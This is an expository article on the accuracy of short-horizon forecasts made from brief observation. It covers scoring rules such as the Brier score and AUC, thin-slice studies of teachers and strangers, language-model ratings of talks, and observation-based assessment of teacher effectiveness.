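# How well people forecast near-term performance from brief observation

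## What counts as a short-horizon forecast and how its accuracy is scored

People in many settings make forecasts from a brief look at someone or something. A spectator at a basketball game watches a player settle at the free-throw line, predicts that the shot will go in, and finds out a second or two later whether the forecast was right. A triage nurse, who sorts arriving patients by urgency, sees a patient for a few minutes and expects the hospital to admit them. A student sits through one lecture and expects the class to rate the teacher well at the end of term.

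Researchers in psychology, sport science, emergency medicine and statistics all study such forecasts but use different words for the same things. Here, the spectator is the judge, a person who makes a forecast after observing the case, which in this example is a single shot. The outcome is the later event or measurement against which researchers score the forecast, and the horizon is the time between the forecast and the outcome. A cue is an observable feature that a judge or a model can use to forecast the outcome, such as the player's balance or record of earlier free throws. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs across all cases, so a player who makes 70 of every 100 free throws has a base rate of 70%. A statistical model is a formula or program that turns recorded cues into a forecast, usually with weights estimated from past cases. The simplest model uses no cues and always forecasts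 the base rate, yet it is harder to beat than it may seem.

Horizons in this literature run from under a second to several months. The outcome of a free throw is known within seconds. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, collected triage nurses' forecasts of admission at six hospitals, where the outcome is usually known within hours. Teacher ratings can take months. The length of the horizon is separate from the length of the observation. A judge can watch ten seconds of video (psychologists call an excerpt of behaviour of up to five minutes a thin slice) and forecast an outcome three months away, or watch a whole tennis match and forecast only the next point.

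### Forecasting, recognising and agreeing

Judgements about a present state can look like forecasts. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* of Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur. The same distinction applies to human judgement. A nurse who notices that a patient is short of breath is recognising a present state, but one who says that the patient will spend the night on a ward is making a forecast. That forecast can be wrong even if every observation behind it was correct, because the patient may respond to treatment or the hospital may run out of beds.

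Judges can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* reviews evidence that people largely agree on who looks or sounds threatening, and warns against confusing that reliability with accuracy. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for agreement, may also overstate it. Research on first impressions tends to use several criteria. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* lists agreement between the judge and the person judged, consensus among judges, and successful prediction of behaviour. It recommends collecting as many criteria as possible, but only the prediction of behaviour tests a forecast in the sense used here.

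### Scoring one judge on 100 free throws

Suppose a player takes 100 free throws and makes 70. Before each shot the judge watches the player set up and states a probability. On 50 shots the judge says 80%, and 40 of those go in. On the other 50 the judge says 60%, and 30 go in.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. This judge's calibration is perfect, since 80% of the "80%" shots and 60% of the "60%" shots went in. Real forecasters rarely repeat the same number, so researchers usually sort forecasts into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with how often the events in it occurred. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, is the expected calibration error. This error depends on how the analyst draws the bins, which is one reason Van Calster, Collins and colleagues prefer a plot to a single number in *Performance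 evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024).

The percentage of correct calls, probably the most familiar measure, doesn't reflect this judge's ability to tell the shots apart. The judge's forecasts of 80% and 60% are both above 50%, so all 100 count as calls of "in", and 70 of them are correct. Someone who knew only that 70% of the shots go in would also call "in" every time and get the same score.

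The Brier score does pick up the difference. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a made shot counts as 1 and a miss as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the shot goes in and 0.64 if it misses, while a forecast of 60% costs 0.16 or 0.36. Over the whole set:

(40 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.20

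Someone who says 70% before every shot gets (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950) introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to score rain forecasts without encouraging forecasters to misstate their beliefs. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. If a shot has an 80% chance, the average penalty is 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for rounding up to 100%. Counting correct calls does not penalize this exaggeration. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a benchmark that tests AI language models on live prediction-market questions, gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. One forecaster who says 60% and another who says 100% make the same call and are right equally often, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

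The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then occurs scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast afterward.

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate cases where the event occurs from cases where it does not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Suppose 50 shots are forecast at 80% and 40 go in, while another 50 are forecast at 60% and 30 go in. Pairing each of the 70 made shots with each of the 30 misses gives 2,100 pairs. The made shot has the higher forecast in 800 pairs (40 × 20), the miss has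 the higher forecast in 300 (30 × 10), and the remaining 1,000 are ties. The AUC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Psychologists more often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It suits outcomes that are not simply yes or no, such as ratings. For the free throws, the covariance of forecasts and outcomes is 0.01 and their standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.46, so the correlation is about 0.22.

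Clinical studies often use a threshold to convert each forecast to a "yes" or "no". Sensitivity is the share of events that got a "yes", specificity is the share of non-events that got a "no", and positive predictive value is the share of "yes" forecasts that came true. If a coach counts only the "80%" shots as a "yes", sensitivity is 40/70 (57%), specificity is 20/30 (67%) and positive predictive value is 80%. If the coach lowers the threshold to 60%, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to zero, even though the judge's forecasts are the same.

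Now make the judge overconfident. On the same shots, the judge says 95% instead of 80%, and 45% instead of 60%.

| Forecasts | Brier score | AUC | Correlation | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 70% |
| 95% and 45% on the same shots | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 60% |
| 70% every time | 0.21 | 0.50 | undefined | 70% |

The AUC stays put because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, and the correlation stays put because the new forecasts are just the old ones stretched. By the Brier score, however, the overconfident judge does worse than someone who never looks at the player. (A calibration slope below 1 is the usual statistical sign of forecasts that are too extreme.)

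The same split between discrimination and calibration appears in real data. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Malignancy is a present state, not a future outcome, but the arithmetic is the same. Among 894 patients, the model had a very good AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but make the probabilities useless for deciding on surgery.

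### How little a calibrated judge can add

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the judge's contribution visible. In the form that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out, it reads:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecast and the event frequency in each bin, and it is 0 for the original judge. Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequency in each bin and the overall base rate. The frequencies of 80% and 60% are each 0.1 from the base rate of 70%, so resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can change it. Miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.20.

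Observation therefore gave the judge a Brier score only 0.01 better than the base-rate forecast's. The scaled Brier score (also called the Brier skill score) expresses this improvement as a share of the base-rate score: 1 − 0.20/0.21, or about 5%. The judge's perfect calibration avoided a penalty but did not produce the improvement, since a constant forecast of 70% is also perfectly calibrated. According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), always forecasting the base rate is the only way to combine perfect calibration with no discrimination.

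Calibration alone can favour the less useful forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which cardinal is more likely to be chosen. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five front-runners, or 20%, becomes pope, so this better-informed forecaster looks miscalibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favours the better-informed forecaster, at roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

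Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not show that forecasts are useful, and that the most useful forecasts tend to lie near 0 or 100%. Ten rain forecasts in that paper scored 0.19, against 0.42 for forecasting the base rate every time. Both scores are double their modern equivalents because Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain". The improvement is far larger than the spectator's, but it rests on only ten forecasts. Over several months of six-hour forecasts, the Weather Bureau's staff were disillusioned to find how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

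Luck is also a concern with the free throws. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates how large a gap in Brier scores must be before chance is an implausible explanation. For two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the gap must be about 0.02 over 100 questions. The judge and the base rate differ by exactly 0.1 on every shot, so a margin of 0.01 could easily be chance, and by the same formula it would take more than 400 shots to rule that out. MacKay won a departmental World Cup forecasting tournament of 64 matches by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck.

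### Why scores from different studies do not rank

A Brier score of 0.20, an AUC of 0.62, a correlation of 0.22 and 70% correct calls can all describe the same judge's forecasts of the same shots. A reader who saw these scores in four separate papers might well conclude that one judge was decent and another had almost no skill. Converting between the scores requires the base rate and the spread of the forecasts, but papers often omit one of these.

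Comparing forecasters on the same measure can still mislead when their cases have different base rates. A nurse in a department that admits one patient in ten can get a Brier score of 0.09 by saying "10%" every time. That looks much better than the spectator's 0.20 but shows no ability to tell patients apart. Mixing base rates within one set of cases causes a related distortion. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the 50% questions averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.10, which is a better score.

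The scaled Brier score helps somewhat, but MacKay argues that no rescaling makes scores from different sets of events fairly comparable, because rescaling also stretches the variation that comes from skill. Some AI benchmarks also adjust for question difficulty. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty, so that forecasters are not penalized for facing hard questions. This correction is only as good as the difficulty estimates, which are hard to obtain when only one nurse has made a forecast for each patient.

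AUC does not depend directly on the base rate, but it does depend on the mix of cases. A judge who watches professionals and beginners take turns at the line will get a higher AUC than a judge who watches one professional all evening, because professionals are easy to tell from beginners. Studies also often report AUC without calibration. *Risk prediction for individual patients* looked at 44 abstracts that tested two well-known heart-risk scores and found that 96% reported the AUC but only 22% reported any calibration figures.

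### A fair test of judge against model

These problems mostly go away when the judge and the model forecast the same cases at the same moment and the researchers score both with the same measure. If nurses decline to forecast for patients they find puzzling, the cases no longer match, so the researchers should drop those patients from the model's score too or report how many there were.

A forecast's accuracy also depends on when it is made. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Brier scores for both AI models and the betting market generally improved as the event drew closer. Several models beat the market when the event was still far off, but the market overtook them in the final hours. If a hospital study compares a nurse's forecast at the patient's arrival with a model's forecast made two hours later with blood results, any difference in accuracy mostly reflects the extra time and the blood test.

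It is harder to give all forecasters the same information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* does this for models by giving each one identical news and market prices, which tests reasoning separately from searching. A nurse sees the patient's colour and hears their breathing, while a model may have only the electronic record. A study may set out to test the effect of that difference, but if the nurse's forecasts are more accurate, this may show that observing the patient helps rather than that nurses weigh evidence better than models do.

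The model must also be tested on new cases, and Collins and colleagues require that these not overlap with the data developers used to build or tune it. A formula adjusted to fit these 100 free throws could score very well on them and still be useless for predicting the next one. A subtler risk in tests on past events is that later knowledge can leak in. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

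Studying people can change the forecasts they make. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 134,891 past visits to an emergency department, partly because earlier studies had enrolled nurses in advance and introduced Hawthorne effects, in which people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. A nurse's forecast may also reach the doctor who decides on admission and help bring about the predicted outcome. The spectator at the free-throw line has much less influence on the outcome, if any.

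## How much observation a judge needs

Psychologists usually use recordings to test whether longer observation improves a forecast, because recordings let them control exactly how much each judge sees. When people watch the same recordings at several lengths, longer viewing often helps somewhat, up to a minute or two. The best-known finding in this research is that a few seconds are enough and that watching for longer adds nothing. There is decent evidence that a few seconds are enough, but the evidence that longer viewing adds nothing comes from very small samples and from comparisons between unlike studies.

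### From a classroom tape to a correlation

In *Half a Minute*, an example of the thin-slice method, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) started with videotapes of 13 graduate students, each teaching a class of about an hour at a private university. They cut three ten-second clips from each tape, one from the first ten minutes, one from the middle and one from the last ten minutes. The clips showed only the teacher, so judges could not take cues from the faces of students in the class. The researchers put all 39 clips on one tape in mixed order and turned the sound off, so judges could see the teachers' movement, posture and expressions but could not hear their words.

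Nine untrained female undergraduates watched each clip once and rated the teacher from 1 to 9 on 15 qualities, including confidence, warmth, honesty and anxiety. The researchers did not ask them to predict how students would rate the teacher, but later treated a favourable impression as a prediction of favourable ratings.

The researchers averaged the nine judges' ratings on each of the 15 qualities, then added up the averages, with anxiety reversed, to give each teacher a single score. Adding them up was reasonable because the qualities mostly rose and fell together (a single underlying factor accounted for 71% of the variation). Across the 13 teachers, this score correlated at .76 with the average rating that the teacher's own students gave at the end of the semester.

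That correlation measures only discrimination, since no judge stated a probability. It is also based on the averaged ratings of nine judges, which usually correlate better with an outcome than one person's ratings do. The outcome was the students' opinion of the teacher, not how much they learned.

The choice of teachers probably helped too, because teachers are easier to tell apart when their ratings differ widely. Staff at the university's teaching centre picked the tapes to cover a wide range, and the student ratings ran from 42 to 92 on a percentage scale.

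Good looks might explain the correlation, since they could sway both judges and students, so two more judges rated each teacher's attractiveness from a still image. Those ratings correlated at .32 with the student ratings, and adjusting for them lowered the panel's correlation only from .76 to .74. Fidgeting had a stronger link to the student ratings (−.70), which were lower for teachers who fidgeted more with their hands.

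### What 13 teachers can show

Ambady and Rosenthal repeated the study with 13 teachers at a private high school and eight judges, this time using the principal's rating of each teacher's effectiveness as the outcome. The judges' ratings correlated .68 with the principal's. The principal had given every teacher a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, so the judges were in effect distinguishing the 5s from the 4s. A range that narrow usually lowers a correlation, which makes .68 rather impressive.

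An assistant who did not know the earlier results then cut random five-second and two-second portions from the ten-second clips, and 32 new judges rated them, with eight judges rating each tape.

| Length of each clip (three per teacher) | Total viewing | College teachers | School teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds | .76 | .68 |
| 5 seconds | 15 seconds | .44 | .47 |
| 2 seconds | 6 seconds | .71 | .31 |

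Judgments from six seconds of silent video had a correlation of .71 with the opinions students had formed over a whole semester. That is surprisingly high, but any correlation from 13 cases is very uncertain, even the .76 from the longest clips. An interval for a correlation is usually calculated with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which turns r into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution and a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = .76, z is 0.996. With 13 teachers the standard error is 1/√10, or 0.316, so the 95% interval extends 0.62 either side, from 0.376 to 1.616. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about .36 to .92, or from moderate to very strong. For the school teachers' two-second clips, where r was .31, the same calculation gives an interval from −.29 to .74.

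Ambady and Rosenthal found no significant differences between the three clip lengths. For the school teachers, the correlation fell by more than half between the ten-second and two-second clips, but the test for a trend gave p = .13. That one-sided result implies that the correlation would have had to fall from .68 at ten seconds to below about .10 at two seconds for the drop to be significant. A test this weak would miss almost any plausible effect of length, so the study does not establish whether length matters.

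The college figures fall and then rise as the clips get longer, so they are hard to read as an effect of length. The judges of the five-second clips agreed with one another more closely than the judges of the two-second clips did (the reliability of their averaged ratings was .90 against .73), yet their ratings predicted the outcome less well. Chance seems the most likely explanation. The six correlations do support the view that strangers' impressions from silent clips carry some information about how students and principals rate a teacher. All six are positive and their combined value is .59, although they come from only 26 teachers.

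The two-second clips also came from three points in the class, so their six seconds sample more of a teacher's behaviour than the first six seconds after the teacher walks in. The study did not test judgments based on those first six seconds.

### Comparing lengths across studies

The idea that longer observation adds nothing also had a broader basis. Ambady and Rosenthal's 1992 meta-analysis, *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, statistically pooled 38 independent results from 44 studies. Each study had to show judges no more than five minutes of each person in total and compare their ratings with something other than the person's self-description, such as an objective fact or a supervisor's assessment. The average correlation was .39, with a 95% interval of .34 to .48, and all 38 results were positive.

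A correlation of .39 corresponds to about 15% of the variation in the outcome. It also combines forecasting with other tasks. In 16 of the 38 results, judges had to recognise whether someone was lying, and in a few others, whether a patient was depressed or anxious.

Ambady and Rosenthal found no trend when they sorted the results by total viewing time. The average was .33 for half a minute or less, .44 for 30 to 60 seconds, .39 for one to two minutes and .45 for four to five minutes. But only eight of the 38 results came from more than two minutes of viewing, and just one of those came from between two and three minutes.

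The studies also differed in many ways besides the length of observation. One used an estimated 3.5 seconds of behaviour to distinguish types of families, while another used five minutes to detect lies. If detecting lies is harder, the extra viewing time may only make up for the difficulty. There is some sign of this in the data, since lie detection had the lowest average correlation of any kind of outcome (.31, against .47 for social outcomes such as teacher effectiveness) and made up five of the eight results from observations longer than two minutes.

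Researchers also choose clip lengths to suit the task. In *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of research that compares slices, Murphy and Hall (2021) mention a test of sensitivity to nonverbal cues whose designers cut the clips from five seconds to two to get the difficulty right. If researchers tend to use shorter clips for easy tasks and longer ones for hard tasks, comparisons across studies will show no gain in accuracy from longer clips, even if every task gets easier with more time. A 2008 meta-analysis of exposures from under a second to 45 minutes also found no trend, but Murphy and Hall point out that it has the same weakness.

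### The same recordings at several lengths

It is better to keep the recordings the same and vary only how much of them people see. *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* (Carney, Colvin and Hall, 2007) did this with 30 students, each filmed in a five-minute conversation with a stranger of the opposite sex. The 334 judges watched with the sound on. Each judge saw clips of ten students, all of the same length (5, 20, 45, 60 or 300 seconds), and rated the students' mood, personality and intelligence. The researchers compared the personality ratings with questionnaires from the students, their friends and their parents, the intelligence ratings with a short test, and the mood ratings with trained coders' descriptions of the behaviour on the tape.

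| Judged quality | 5 s | 20 s | 45 s | 60 s | 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .41 | .46 | .52 | .55 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .26 | .28 | .34 | .39 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .09 | .12 | .17 | .21 |
| Negative mood | .31 | .35 | .31 | .33 | .28 |
| Intelligence | .24 | .20 | .22 | .24 | .21 |
| Average of all eight qualities | .17 | .25 | .26 | .28 | .31 |

Average accuracy nearly doubled between five seconds and five minutes of observation, and more than half of the gain came in the first 20 seconds. (Carney and colleagues calculated a correlation for each judge and then averaged them, which gives lower figures than pooling judgments, as in the .76 for a panel of nine.) The benefit of more time depended heavily on what people were judging. They became much more accurate about extraversion, but were as accurate about negative mood and intelligence after five seconds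 as after five minutes.

Carney and colleagues recommend 60 seconds as the best trade-off, partly because extending the time to 300 seconds brought no significant gain. That comparison has the same problem as the teacher studies, since only 24 judges watched the full five minutes. *Adjustment of Assessors' First Impressions Differs by Student Ethnicity*, a study of how assessors revise their marks for filmed performances, still cited the result among its reasons for stopping each five-minute video after 60 seconds.

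Judging personality or intelligence is also recognition, not forecasting, and Carney and colleagues note that length need not affect predictions of other outcomes in the same way. The five studies in *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* (2019) come a little closer to forecasting. They measured six behaviours, including smiling, nodding and gazing, in one-minute slices and in the full five-minute videos, then compared how well each set of measurements predicted something else about the people or the conversation. Murphy and Hall count 33 such outcomes. One-minute slices predicted somewhat less well than the full videos, but the first two minutes together did nearly as well for five of the six behaviours. "Predicted" is used loosely here, since the outcome did not have to come later than the behaviour. The studies also measured how much information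 a stretch of behaviour holds, and a judge may not use all of it.

Other studies in Murphy and Hall's review had mixed results on how much length matters. In one, slices of job interviews always predicted ratings of the applicants less well than the whole interview did. In another, ratings of charisma from 5, 15 or 30 seconds of silent video predicted ratings of leadership potential about as well as ratings from the full minute. Personality judgements were slightly more accurate after 25 to 30 minutes of video than after 5 to 10 minutes (.26 against .22, quoted by Carney and colleagues), but no better after three hours in someone's company than after 50 minutes. A stranger seems to pick up most of what they can early, with small gains after that.

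### Which minute to watch

The part of a conversation a clip comes from can matter about as much as the clip's length. Carney and colleagues took their shorter clips from the first, third or fifth minute. Averaging their figures over the eight qualities gives a correlation of about .17 for clips from the first minute and .27 for clips from either the third or the fifth. That difference is almost as large as the difference in correlation between five-second and one-minute clips.

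The effect of a clip's timing is clearest for extraversion. Five seconds from the first minute gave a correlation of .02, too low to be useful, while five seconds from the third minute gave .42, much better than 20 seconds from the first minute (.15). With 60-second clips the difference nearly vanished, at .50 for the first minute and .55 for the third. Carney and colleagues had expected something like this, reasoning that strangers are awkward while they introduce themselves and act more like themselves once they relax.

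Researchers now often leave out the start of a recording. In *How Long?*, Murphy, Ruben and colleagues (2025) compared ways of measuring nonverbal behaviour in five sets of recordings, using two- or three-minute slices that all began after the first minute. But the opening is not always a poor sample. Murphy and Hall describe research on medical visits in which impressions of the first minute were about as closely related to patients' satisfaction as impressions of three separate minutes combined.

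How much observation a judge needs also depends on which behaviour they rely on. A short sample is enough for gaze, because how much someone looks at their partner in one minute is a good guide to how much they do so in another. A judge who relies on talkativeness needs to watch for longer, because in the studies that Murphy and Hall summarise, speaking time in one slice did not reasonably predict speaking time in any other.

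### Language models and the opening of a talk

Human raters tire quickly, which limits how many excerpt lengths a study can test. In *The Art of Audience Engagement*, Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by using language models to rate transcripts of 128 science talks, each 8 to 12 minutes long. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models since surpassed by newer ones, scored the opening 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 75% of each talk as well as the full text. They used five sets of instructions and had no memory of earlier ratings. The researchers then correlated the rating of each excerpt with the rating of the full talk.

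The average correlation was .19 for the first 1% of the talk, .44 for the first 5% and .61 for the first 10%, which is roughly a minute. It then largely levelled off, reaching .64 at 20%, .70 at 50% and .72 at 75%.

Schmälzle and colleagues link their result to the "seven-second rule" of public-speaking manuals, the idea that listeners decide within moments whether a speaker deserves their attention. The rule has little support in their data. Seven seconds is a little over 1% of such a talk, and at 1% the correlations ranged from .00 to .33, depending on the model and the instructions.

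A more serious problem is that the same models supplied both ratings. The correlation compares a model's score for the opening with its own score for the full text, without any audience ratings. If a model favors polished phrasing that listeners do not care about, that bias raises both scores. Some agreement is also built in because the opening is part of the full text.

The rest of the talk may still add information, even though the curve flattens. Scores from three-quarters of the text correlated at only .72 with scores from the full version, which suggests that the models' scores contain a good deal of noise. That noise would keep the curve low however much text the models received.

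To check the models' ratings, the study had 60 people read and rate the first 20% of 24 talks. Their average ratings correlated at .69 with the models', but with so few talks the 95% interval runs from about .40 to .86. Only the models rated whole talks, so the study cannot show whether the first minute forecasts what listeners think at the end.

Testing this requires an outcome from outside the model. *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks* (2026) compares models' ratings of talks with one such outcome, audience engagement, but does not compare slices of different lengths. It also describes earlier work on 32 physics courses, in which model ratings of lecture transcripts raised the explanatory power of statistical models of students' perceptions from 18.9% to 38.3%.

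### More channels instead of more seconds

Researchers can also give a judge more information without making the clip longer. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept every clip at about 20 seconds and varied whether judges read a transcript, heard the sound or watched the video with sound. The clips showed 96 pairs of people, and half the pairs already knew each other. All the pairs discussed the same type of icebreaker question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic didn't reveal which pairs knew each other.

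People who read the transcript could not tell acquaintances from strangers and were right 49.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Sound raised this to 56.3%, and sound with pictures to 60.9%. A majority vote of the roughly 30 people who watched each video was right 71.9% of the time. The best AI model on video was right 66.7% of the time, the same as the best model given only sound. It strongly favoured the answer "strangers", recognising 91.7% of strangers but only 41.7% of acquaintances.

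The study by Girard and colleagues also tested recognition of a present fact, and because it used only one clip length, it cannot show what a longer look would add. Girard and colleagues suggest that a short slice may already carry most of the available signal, which could reconcile Ambady and Rosenthal's flat result with the gains that Carney and colleagues found. Their data also hint that more time would not help in every case. Most people misjudged a handful of pairs in text, sound and video alike, and accuracy varied six to seven times as much between pairs as between raters.

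## Forecasting other people's opinions and forecasting measured results

In Ambady and Rosenthal's college study, strangers' impressions of silent clips predicted end-of-term student ratings well, but those ratings were also impressions, formed over a longer time. If a lively manner sways both strangers and students, the strangers can predict the ratings accurately because the students share their bias. That shared bias would not help them predict how students score on a test of what they have learned.

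A made-up example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that 20% of the variation in strangers' ratings of teachers comes from differences in teaching skill, 50% from a shared liking for lively people, and 30% from each rater's quirks. Suppose also that students' ratings have the same make-up and that skill and liveliness are unrelated. A stranger's ratings will then correlate at .70 with another stranger's or a student's, but at only √0.20, or about .45, with teaching skill. If liveliness accounted for 70% of the variation and skill for none, strangers would agree with each other and with students just as closely, but their ratings would be unrelated to skill.

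### Judges who agreed and were wrong

In *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?*, Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu (2011) ran three experiments in which judges tried to identify effective teachers. The researchers already knew how successful the teachers were at raising pupils' test scores, and they made the conditions more favourable to the judges each time. In all three experiments, the judges agreed closely with one another but did no better than chance.

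The first experiment used clips of maths lessons taught by seven primary-school teachers in California, and the other two used clips of eight teachers in Tennessee. The Tennessee teachers should have been easy to tell apart, because four had been at least half a standard deviation above the district average for raising scores in each of the previous three years, and the other four at least half a standard deviation below it.

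Experience in observing classrooms did not improve accuracy. In the third experiment, Strong and colleagues found that trained observers using an observation instrument, the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), were still no better than 50% accurate. Primary-school children were the most accurate judges in the first experiment, though they were not very accurate either. The researchers suspected that the children guessed, while the adults' ideas about good teaching misled them.

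Those ideas seem to have centred on whether pupils looked engaged, which judges relied on heavily. But pupils can look attentive without learning much. A cue that everyone notices but has little to do with the outcome would produce both the high agreement and the low accuracy. Some CLASS items about specific teaching behaviour did predict effectiveness, so the recordings contained useful information that the judges' overall verdicts did not reflect.

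Strong and colleagues concluded that judges cannot identify successful teachers, "no matter how experienced". That is a broad conclusion to draw from 15 teachers. If two or three of them happened to seem much better or worse than their results, nearly every judge would have misjudged the same teachers, and adding more judges would not have helped.

### What a value-added score measures

The outcome in these experiments was a value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. In a typical calculation, described in *Examining High and Low Value-Added Mathematics Instruction* (Hill, Blazar and colleagues, 2013), a statistical model predicts each pupil's end-of-year score from the pupil's earlier maths and reading scores, characteristics such as eligibility for free school meals, and the make-up of the class and school. The teacher's score is the part of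 the gap between actual and predicted results that the teacher's pupils have in common, over several classes and years. Schools can calculate such scores only where pupils sit annual tests, which is the case for roughly a quarter of American school teachers, according to Education Next's *Evaluating Teacher Effectiveness*.

The scores are noisy. One disruptive pupil, or a dog barking outside on test day, can shift a whole class's results. Hill and colleagues cite studies in which teachers' scores in adjacent years correlated at only .2 to .5. This noise limits any judge's accuracy. If the year-to-year correlation is .48, even someone who knew each teacher's lasting effect perfectly could expect a correlation of only √0.48, or about .69, with a single year's scores.

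However, noise does little to explain the judges' poor forecasts in the 2011 experiments, because the researchers had picked Tennessee teachers whose results had been consistent for three years. Those teachers were also in the same high and low groups in the year of the recordings. Noise also doesn't explain the weak results of the Measures of Effective Teaching project, an American study that collected more than 20,000 filmed lessons. Scores from four established observation instruments correlated at .09 to .27 with a single year's value-added in primary-school maths, and correcting for noise in the value-added scores raised the range only to .12 to .34.

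More observation does not solve the problem either. Hill and colleagues had trained observers watch at least five full maths lessons, each about an hour long, from each of 27 teachers. The teachers came in equal numbers from the top, middle and bottom fifths of their districts on value-added. The observers discussed each teacher in groups, predicted which fifth the teacher belonged to, and were wrong about half the time. Random guessing would be wrong two-thirds of the time, so they did better than chance overall, but in one of the three districts they were wrong about three-quarters of the teachers.

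Hill and colleagues suggest that some of what raises test scores is hard to see in a lesson. Teachers prepare pupils for tests at particular times of year, when observers may not be there, and a technique that works with one class may fail with another. An observer can record that a teacher used the technique but may not know whether it suited that class.

### Six items and twenty minutes

The 2011 failure prompted Gargani and Strong to build a better instrument. They suspected that irrelevant personal preferences biased the judges, and that a short list of specific things to look for might reduce that bias. In 2014 they described the result, the Rapid Assessment of Teacher Effectiveness (RATE). Raters train for four hours, watch the first 20 minutes of one maths lesson, and score six items on a three-point scale: the lesson's objective, how the teacher delivers it, the questions the teacher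 asks, the clarity of the explanations, time on task, and how well the pupils seem to understand. Two raters score the lesson separately, compare notes and may then revise their scores.

They tested RATE in seven small studies while developing it. In the first, two undergraduates with no teaching experience used an early, longer version on full lessons by six teachers and sorted all six correctly into high and low value-added. Random sorting would get all six right one time in 15. The next four studies used the eight Tennessee teachers again. Five pairs of raters each classified six of the eight correctly, and one pair got all eight right when it rescored the same videos with a revised rubric.

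Gargani and Strong put the probability of five pairs all doing this well by chance at .001, which overstates the evidence. A pair that picked four "high" teachers at random would get at least six of the eight right 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. The probability that five pairs would all do so is roughly .001 only if their errors are independent. All five pairs watched the same eight teachers, so whatever made one pair right or wrong about a teacher probably affected the others too. The developers had also dropped rubric items that did not track value-added, and then tested the six-item version on these same teachers rather than on new ones.

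The last two studies are much better evidence. They used 27 volunteer teachers, all but one of them new, and the researchers did not select for extreme scores.

| Raters | Teachers classified correctly | Correlation with that year's value-added |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 21 of 27 (78%) | .40 |
| Six | 19 of 27 (70%) | .20 |
| Both sets combined | not reported | .37 |

Fifteen of the 27 teachers were above the district average, so calling every teacher "above average" would have been right 56% of the time. The raters were right more often, and their combined correlation of .37 is higher than any the established instruments achieved with single-year scores. But with 27 teachers, the 95% confidence interval for .37 runs from about −.01 to .66, and the established instruments were tested on different teachers in different districts. Gargani and Strong planned to test RATE against the other instruments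 on the same videos, which would be a fairer comparison.

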